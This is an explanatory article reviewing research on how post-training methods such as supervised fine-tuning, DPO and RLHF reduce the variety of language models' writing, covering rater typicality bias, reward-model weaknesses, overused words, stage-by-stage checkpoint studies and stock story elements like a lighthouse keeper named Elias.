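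In another experiment, the same team used a reward model to tune a small chat model on requests from real users. The scores rose a good deal, but the average number of clearly different answers to a creative prompt barely changed, from 4.0 to between 3.9 and 4.0 with two standard methods. Another measure of variety, based on meaning, fell by about an eighth. A perfectly tuned model would probably have lost much more variety, so this training seems to have stopped well short of the optimum. The formula gives the direction in which tuning pushes a model, but how far the model moves has to be measured.

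GX-Chen and colleagues also considered a penalty that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which some researchers had expected to preserve variety. Under common settings, both kinds of penalty tend to concentrate the model on a single group of high-reward answers, according to the abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the version of the paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

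### A preference for familiar text

The argument so far doesn't explain why the winning answer would be a typical one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the raters are the cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. If raters share this *typicality bias*, they will rate familiar, predictable text higher even when a less usual answer is equally good.

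The researchers model the reward as

r(y) = quality(y) + α × ln π₀(y),

where π₀(y) is the probability of the answer under a base model, a rough measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical answer got the higher rating for helpfulness.

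The more typical answer got the higher rating more often than chance would predict. The estimated α was 0.57 with one large base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. When an answer's advantage in typicality rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Estimates of α from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

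However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be badly organized or awkwardly worded, which would lower both its helpfulness rating and its probability under a base model. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The team also found that in four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one between 54% and 62% of the time. These comparisons didn't control for the quality of the answers, and GPT-4, not people, made the judgements in one dataset.

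Putting the biased reward into the RLHF solution gives

π(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + α ÷ β) × exp(quality(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z.

Among answers of equal quality, tuning raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α ÷ β. This sharpening works like a low temperature applied to whole answers instead of single words. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, the power is 12.4, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.08. If the lighthouse endings in the earlier example were all equally good, the tuned model would almost always choose the ghost ending.

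### Whether the bias is strong enough to flatten a whole story

There is a problem with using 0.57 in this way. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For an answer of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T. If raters respond to the average, the power for the whole answer is only

1 + α ÷ (β × T).

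With α at 0.57, this makes a very large difference for anything longer than a few words:

| Length of the answer | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 12.4 | 58 | 571 |
| 10 tokens | 2.1 | 6.7 | 58 |
| 200 tokens | 1.06 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

A power of 1 means no sharpening. If the lighthouse stories differ in probability only because of their endings, then for a 200-token story with β at 0.05, the probability of the ghost ending would rise from 40% to about 44%, not to 100%.

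The measured bias can therefore explain a severe loss of variety in very short answers, such as a character's name or the title of a poem. For a page of fiction, it explains only a mild loss unless β is very small. The true effect could be larger, because readers may care much more about a familiar ending than its small share of the tokens would suggest. An average over all the tokens in an answer would miss this. Researchers could test it by asking people to rate stories that differ only in how common the ending is.

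Longer texts can lose variety even without typicality bias, because majority amplification needs only a small difference in reward, whatever its cause.

### Expert and ordinary readers

If small preferences matter this much, so does the choice of raters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how trained writers and ordinary readers judged the same texts. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. They gave the same instructions and examples to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers then judged each other's passages against the models' without knowing which were which, and 131 college-educated readers without special training made the same blind comparisons. Each verdict was the majority view of three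 writers or five ordinary readers.

The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs. The ordinary readers preferred it in 44.0%, which is too close to half to establish a preference. The experts also agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the ordinary readers between 0.07 and 0.22.

Ordinary readers and experts also gave different explanations. Ordinary readers often praised a passage because it "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for writing them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, specific images, and whether the emotion felt justified. They also objected when a passage explained too much.

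The experts may have preferred the human passages partly because the writers had similar training to their own. Still, the result shows that a model can learn very different things from the same texts depending on who rates them. In a related study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 general readers did favour the AI passages for writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained readers again strongly preferred the human ones.

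Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analysed five earlier datasets in which 101 people had rated 1,471 short narratives. How often readers preferred the AI text varied enormously:

| Readers | Texts by people | Preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses by average writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Short stories | 23% |
| Literary critics and scholars | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
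| Critics and professional writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2% |

The experts also saw much better human writing, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the readers and how much from the texts. To study the readers' preferences more closely, the researchers trained a separate model of each reader's choices, using 17 measurable features of the texts, and grouped the readers by which features mattered to them. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in emotional tone. Marco and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in taste, though some of it may still come from the different texts.

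A text's predictability mattered about equally to both groups, which is some evidence against the idea that typicality bias is mainly a weakness of untrained readers. But the measure doesn't show whether readers liked or disliked predictability, so the two groups could have had opposite preferences.

None of these studies used AI companies' raters, and those companies can hire experts. But experts are expensive, and most chatbot requests aren't for literary fiction. Someone who wants to fix a boiler is right to prefer instructions that are easy to follow. If the same reward model also scores stories, it may apply that preference to them, where it does harm.

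### What reward models learn about good writing

Good raters help only if the reward model learns their taste. Reward models score as high as 95% on RewardBench, which emphasizes safety, factual errors and following instructions. But the standard reward models in *Beyond Correctness* picked the better-liked of two competent texts only 52.7% of the time.

That average is slightly unfair because one of the four standard models specialises in mathematics. Its results on English texts also almost match, genre by genre, those of a much larger general model, which looks like a copying error in the paper. Without the mathematics model and the suspect English results, the average rises to 54.9%, still close to guessing. Larger reward models did no better than smaller ones, and the same model could be good at one genre and very bad at another.

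A reward model that can't recognize good writing can still do harm by making the tuned model's stories less varied. It gives slightly different scores to different stories, and a small β turns a slight difference into a strong preference. The tuned model would then settle on one kind of story for no good literary reason, even though no one, including the raters, preferred that kind.

Training on literary judgements helps somewhat. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on Reddit votes for stories did better than language models without such training. The reward models still disagreed with people about 40% of the time when judging newly generated stories. Reddit votes also depend on when someone posts and what is popular there, so even predicting them perfectly wouldn't amount to good literary judgement.

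Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built from, not from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the single words that several reward models scored highest after training. The top words included "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility" for one built from Google's Gemma, and "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination" for one built from Meta's Llama. A high score for a word by itself doesn't mean a high score for a story that contains it. But if these differences carry over to longer text, two companies could collect ratings from the same people and still get models with different styles because they built their reward models on different language models.

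### Words that models overuse

The best-known stylistic habit of chatbots is overusing words like "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts. They considered several possible causes, including human feedback, but didn't settle on one.

Juzek and Ward (2025) then tested human feedback more directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue each one from the middle. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often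 than the human authors did.

This means the change happened somewhere in post-training, but not necessarily in preference tuning, because the tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning. So the researchers recruited 400 people for an experiment that imitated the work of raters. Most were from African countries, since AI companies often hire raters in poorer English-speaking countries. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the overused words. In the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded careless participants, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

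By the RLHF formula, even such a slight preference could have a large effect. If the two kinds of abstract started out equally likely and β were 0.05, the ideal tuned model would write the kind with more of these words about 87% of the time. At the same β, the 29-fold rise in "underscore" would require only about 54% of raters to prefer a text containing it.

The evidence that raters have this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their simplest test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between abstracts, but the significance they report for it only shows that the share isn't zero. Testing the same figures against 50% gives a z of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2, so the preference could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose abstracts with "nuanced"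 only 46.6% of the time, though the tuned model overused that word more than any other.

Even if the preference is real, it may not reflect what people like to read. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text might treat certain words as a sign of quality. The same raters might find those words tiresome in an article they chose to read.

Human feedback may also cause another habit, the "not X but Y" construction. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the studies of single words. Its own measurements compare tuned models with people, so they can't show whether base models already had the habit.

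### The same formula with different raters

The optimum is narrow whenever β is small and rewards differ, whoever the raters are. It is mediocre only if the ratings reward mediocre work. Recall the imaginary model that writes a superb story once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose all its other stories are competent and familiar and have equal rewards, and β is 0.05. This is how often the ideal tuned model would write the superb story:

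| Raters who prefer the superb story to a familiar one | How often the tuned model writes it |
|---|---|
| 40% | Once in 33 million attempts |
| 50% | Once in 10,000 attempts |
| 60% | One time in four |
| 70% | More than 99.9% of the time |

In the original example, tuning reduced the superb story to once in ten million attempts. Raters would need to choose the familiar story only about 59% of the time to cause that drop. If they instead chose the superb story 70% of the time, the model would write it almost every time, and its stories would be excellent but nearly identical.

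Real training is less likely to reinforce rare work than this table suggests. In RLHF, the reward model can score only what the language model writes. If a model writes a superb story once in 10,000 attempts, and training draws a few dozen stories per prompt, the reward model will probably never score one. Training will instead reinforce the best of the familiar stories, which appear in the samples from the start.

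## Where in training variety is lost

If training on ratings reinforces the familiar stories a model already writes, most of the loss of variety should appear when developers start using ratings. Researchers can check this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Most companies don't release them, and the first public argument about this question went wrong because nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained its models.

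### The first dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compares davinci, a base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, with text-davinci-002, a tuned one. When asked "are bugs real?", the base model gave many different replies, while the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, often with a probability above 99% for each word. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

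Low temperature alone didn't explain this, since raising it to 1.4 made little difference and at 1.9 the answers soon became incoherent. When janus changed some words in the middle of an answer about bugs, the model incorporated the change and then usually returned to nearly the same final sentence. The post called this *mode collapse*, a term from research on an older kind of generative model.

janus blamed RLHF, then learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 hadn't been through it, and added a correction with an apology. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. So people's ratings did shape it, but only by deciding which answers it imitated.

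In 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done this work, tested text-davinci-003, a later model that had actually been trained with RLHF, and found that it didn't favour 97. On four prompts asking for a random number, the spread of answers didn't differ consistently between the base model, the fine-tuned model and the RLHF model.

Asking for a random number is a weak test of variety, though, because the model makes only one choice. Stories can differ in nearly every word and still end the same way. *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from OpenAI about a model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text. Its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Someone who checked only its next-word probabilities might not have noticed the problem.

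Robert Kirk and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2023 and found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), they found that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. This seemed to confirm janus's original suspicion, but the comparison started from a fine-tuned model, so it couldn't show how much variety the fine-tuning had already removed.

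### Measuring the loss at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, starting with the base model. Olmo 3's developers release the checkpoints from every stage of training. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. To measure variety, the researchers mainly used software to calculate the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

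The 13 versions are the base model and three lines of training that descend from it:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR).
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning. It learned from another 2.2 million examples with a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and then went through the same two later stages.
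- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The changes below are in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%:

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
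| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the loss of variety came before any training on preferences. This is probably because the line learned from two teacher models that answer in similar ways, which gave it a narrow range of answers to imitate.

The Instruct line began with a model that had already fallen to 38% of the base model's variety, and its second round of fine-tuning raised that to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources. That is plausible, but further training on almost any new examples might have made the model's output a little more varied, and they didn't test the two explanations separately.

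The order of the stages also affects how much variety each one seems to remove. DPO removed 23 of the Instruct model's remaining 62 points, more than a third, but only 4 of the Think model's remaining 38. Both models finished at about the same level, so DPO's small effect on Think doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Fine-tuning may already have removed variety that DPO would otherwise have removed.

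The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that the problem can be avoided, because these models also improved much less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of its attempts, the RL-Zero models in 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model in 93%. A training method that changes a model less tends to preserve more of its variety.

Other studies disagree about which stage matters most:

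- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model family, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version the order was reversed, with 14.9% for fine-tuning and 25.6% for DPO.
- Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only a little more so. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were also almost the same from one stage to the next.
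- Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study by Liu with the opposite result. In it, supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO destroyed it, so that between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test ended up with only one kind of answer.

These studies used different models, data and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But they rule out simple explanations such as "RLHF removes the variety" or "fine-tuning removes it".

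Only one of these measurements compares RLHF and DPO directly. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, one set of models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and was then trained with either DPO or PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. On a story-writing task, DPO lowered the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO lowered it to 2.19. These drops, of about 8% and 7%, were smaller than the one supervised fine-tuning had already caused.

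### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%. A model that stops giving ten different wrong answers to a sum also becomes less varied, but nothing useful is lost.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the loss of variety among all answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning only removed mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

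| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions about format | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, tuning mostly removed broken programs. A separate measure of program structure suggests that the working programs also became more alike, so the 10% figure may be too low. In mathematics, more than half of the lost variety came from correct solutions becoming more alike.

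Stories have no wrong answers, so a loss of variety in them can't come from removing those. On a set of creative writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The average distance in meaning between stories fell by 63%. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, which is unsurprising because their training didn't reward good stories.

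The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the base model was probably getting stuck in loops, which would make it easy to beat. On a measure of how rarely the texts repeat the same phrases, it scored 0.23 and the Think model scored 0.80. There is also some doubt about the 63%, because the tuned models' stories still counted as distinct on another measure, based on whether two texts contradict each other. The stories may share a tone and a type of setting more than they share a plot.

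Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might have caused the sameness. To test this, the researchers made the models answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on tasks with checkable answers, but variety didn't recover, except in fiction, where it rose slightly.

### What base models already prefer

Supervised fine-tuning could narrow a model's output by teaching it new habits or by bringing out habits it already had. Fortier and colleagues argue for the second explanation, using metaphors as their test.

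Researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a …". They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuning data contained no metaphors on these topics, yet for every topic except hope, one metaphor came up clearly more often than any other.

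Next they tried to change the model's most common comparisons by adding one new metaphor per topic. When the new metaphor used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's answers. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%. In the last version, the new metaphors were about food, and none of the five became common in the model's answers. They gave the model text saying that doubt is a piece of sushi left out too long, and that time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. When they asked the same question about time afterwards, the model didn't use the sandwich comparison, and it called time a river in 48% of its answers.

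A follow-up experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can introduce a new preference, although they conclude that it can only amplify a shared one. The model learned the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training set, which was less than 1% of the examples. A commercial fine-tuning set can contain millions of examples, many written by the same few AI models, and could easily repeat a favourite image that often. The experiment does show that an idea the model was already likely to produce needs far less training than an unlikely one.

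They also tested base models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt was just "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's continuations ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, most of the variety disappeared. The table gives the most common comparison for each topic with this second prompt, and how often it appeared:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
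|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

So a base model can sound like a tuned one if the prompt is written for an assistant. This fits the idea that the prompt determines which kind of author a model imitates, and that post-training makes the assistant the default.

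The preference may not come from human writing, however. All three base models learned from text collected after chatbots became popular, and "Sure! Happy to help." is what a chatbot would write. The models may have learned the metaphors the assistant uses most from earlier assistants' answers on the web. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. Repeating the test on a base model from before 2022 would help to show whether the preference comes from human writing or from chatbots.

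The evidence is also limited to five topics and to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the fine-tuning experiments used one of those models. In the table above, the result for time is by far the most striking, while no comparison for nostalgia or hope accounts for much more than a third of the answers. The most common comparison sometimes changed between the base and tuned versions of Llama, so tuning doesn't always just amplify the base model's first choice.

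### The same answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different companies' models narrow in much the same direction, so a reader who uses several of them sees less variety than if each narrowed in its own. They collected more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

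These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to one request would be anyway. The study's only reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter one. They took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. (This also weakens the stage-by-stage comparison by Fortier and colleagues, who treat scores above 0.7 as a sign of convergence.)

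But the effect didn't vanish. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. And when Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model read the metaphors instead of comparing numbers, a river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They point out that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how often people would make that comparison if asked today. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use it because they suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots.

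Single-word answers allow a cleaner comparison because they can be counted without similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models requests such as "Name a tree". Across the models, 95% of the trees named were oaks, 95% of the tools were hammers and 92% of the vegetables were carrots. When the request was only "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories for which psychologists have collected people's answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

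The models weren't just repeating the most frequent word in their training text. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers. The top answer in a category averaged 63%, when it would have averaged 12% if models had chosen from their own list of answers in proportion to each word's frequency. Word frequency is an imperfect guide here, since people write "potato" for many reasons other than naming a typical vegetable, but something besides frequency affects which answer is most common.

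Parikh also looked at three families of open models with checkpoints from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest toward the common answers, and later stages changed little. Among finished models, those with light tuning or an unusual persona gave the least common answers, and the major companies' assistants gave the most common ones. This fits the idea that heavy post-training causes the sameness, but the companies also differ in their data, model sizes and much else. A model's answers can also be unusual without being varied. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight attempts, while most models said cheddar.

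### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Researchers can use stock characters to trace sameness back to particular training texts. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, 48% had a keeper, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Mara, Elara and clockmakers were also common. The name "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

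Then they searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data are public. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text, even in the fiction. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, 3,053 (about 4%) used at least one of the words. Many of the post-training stories derive from logs of conversations with ChatGPT, so Olmo may have picked up some of its habits from an older model.

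The words became more common in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories in the training data | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Preference tuning could explain how a type of story that makes up 4% of the training stories comes to make up 88% of the output, even if raters preferred it only slightly. Suppose a model began by writing such stories 4% of the time. The RLHF formula with β at 0.05 would raise this to 88% if raters preferred them in about 57% of comparisons. Hamilton and Mimno suggest one possible source of such a preference. Many of the other training stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters, which a story about a lighthouse keeper avoids.

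This remains a guess. The researchers counted the words only in the preferred story of each DPO pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two stories, so it would favor those words only if they were rarer in the rejected ones. No one has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories, either. Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. Much of the training fiction was fan fiction about existing characters, which leaves little room for a new character such as Elias, while "write a story" leaves every choice to the model and so shows its defaults most strongly.

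Removing the stock names might not be enough. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models and found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. When given a list of overused names to avoid, the models overused other names instead. This suggests that the models have a general tendency to repeat the same choice, and that the particular names Elias and Elara are incidental.

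### How much of the blame belongs to RLHF

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF can reduce variety, as the mathematics predicts. But a model can also lose most of its variety without RLHF. Olmo 3's DPO stage used preference pairs from AI models and AI judges, with no human raters, and its reinforcement learning stage used checkable answers. The finished models kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's variety. In most of the open models that researchers have measured stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety at least as much as preference tuning did.

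Human preferences may still have reduced variety indirectly. The examples in modern fine-tuning sets often come from other tuned models, including GPT models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If raters' tastes made those models repetitive, a new model could inherit the repetition by imitation, and a stage-by-stage comparison would then show it as a loss from supervised fine-tuning. Preferences could also have affected text-davinci-002 through supervised fine-tuning, because it learned from samples that people had rated highly. None of these studies measured this effect, which would require fine-tuning one base model on answers by many different people and another on the same number of answers by a tuned model.

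There is more direct evidence that the content of the training signal matters whichever method delivers it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side. With every method, the models learned to choose the favoured side by default, even on topics they hadn't seen in training. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made this effect stronger.

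The models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. Before training, they could usually pick the option that matched either view on request. By the end, Llama 3.1 could almost never do this for both views. In most of these failures, it could no longer identify which option belonged to which side, so it wasn't just refusing the instruction. The test was deliberately extreme because every training example favoured the same view, whereas real post-training mixes many aims. But it shows that narrowing can affect what users can get from a model by asking, as well as what it does by default.

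The loss was easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues trained the worst-affected Llama models for a small number of further updates, in which the models only had to say which option matched which view. Afterwards, the models could follow instructions to take either side on more than 90% of new questions, while their default answers stayed mostly the same. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught them the opposing view from scratch, so the earlier training had probably left most of that knowledge in place.

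## Whether lost variety means worse work, and whether it can be recovered

A model that gives fewer different answers has lost something useful only if some of the missing answers were good. Comparing base and tuned models on creative work can test this, but *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of tuning's side effects rarely do so. Two studies that compared them seem to reach opposite conclusions.

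*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks that need unpredictability. In one task, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and a program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A player who hid at random would win 86% of the rounds. The larger base model won 76%, and the tuned versions won between 31% and 53%. The tuned versions lost more often because their choices were less varied and therefore easier to predict.

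### Poems that were original but not popular

Poetry is harder to score. The researchers asked the larger base model and two tuned versions for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic they held a contest between 15 poems, five picked at random from each model. Paid volunteers on Prolific, a website for online studies, compared the poems in pairs. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks, so that one question wouldn't influence another. This is how many of the four contests each model won:

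| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned by Meta | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests about once in 81 times. But ten of the 15 poems in each contest came from the tuned models, which write in a similar style, so a poem in any other style would have stood out. The base model's coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters and ends with "wake up brain!" One of the tuned models called coffee "a soothing friend". The base model's poem is less expected, but it isn't a great poem.

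The preference results are better evidence about quality. The base model's typical poem ranked low, with a median between tenth and eleventh out of 15. Yet one of its poems won a contest outright, which is close to the one or two wins we would expect for each of three equally good models. A low median with an occasional winner is what we would expect from a model whose quality varies widely. But the evidence is thin, because there were only four contests and each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons.

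West and Potts also found that the volunteers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). A reward model trained on these preferences would push a language model toward pleasant poems, as the tuning claim predicts.

### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. Because random words are extremely varied but useless, they counted differences only between answers of acceptable quality. They tested base and tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts.

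A program counted as good if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as different if they returned different results. For stories, GPT-4.1 mini scored quality and similarity between 0 and 1, and each pair of stories received

score = quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity).

On a measure that combined variety and quality, tuned models scored higher than base models by about 1.5 standard deviations on stories and 1.3 on programs. When the researchers measured variety alone, the base models' stories were more varied by 3.6 standard deviations.

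The formula explains much of this reversal. Two poor stories with quality 0.2 and similarity 0.1 score 0.036. Two competent but similar stories, with quality 0.8 and similarity 0.6, score 0.256, seven times as much. A superb story, with quality 1, paired with one of the poor ones scores only 0.18 if the two are as different as the first pair. A model that writes one superb story among many poor ones therefore gets a low score, although someone who wants a superb story should choose it.

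The story scores also depend on a single AI judge, the same one that nearly always preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's. The program results don't depend on that judge. Working programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-tuned models still produced more distinct working programs overall because so many more of their programs worked.

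Both studies can therefore be right, and which model is more useful depends on how many answers a user draws. Suppose a base model writes a good story 10% of the time, and its good stories are spread evenly over 50 ideas. A tuned model writes a good story 90% of the time but uses only five ideas. This is how many different good ideas each would produce on average:

| Stories drawn | Base model | Tuned model |
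|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 43.2 | 5.0 |

Shypula and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt. In this invented example, the base model overtakes the tuned one at about 53 answers, if someone can pick out the good stories. With real models, this may happen much later or not at all.

### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning had erased the other 45 ideas, no prompt could bring them back. So a prompt that restores variety is evidence that the tuned model can still produce varied ideas but doesn't by default.

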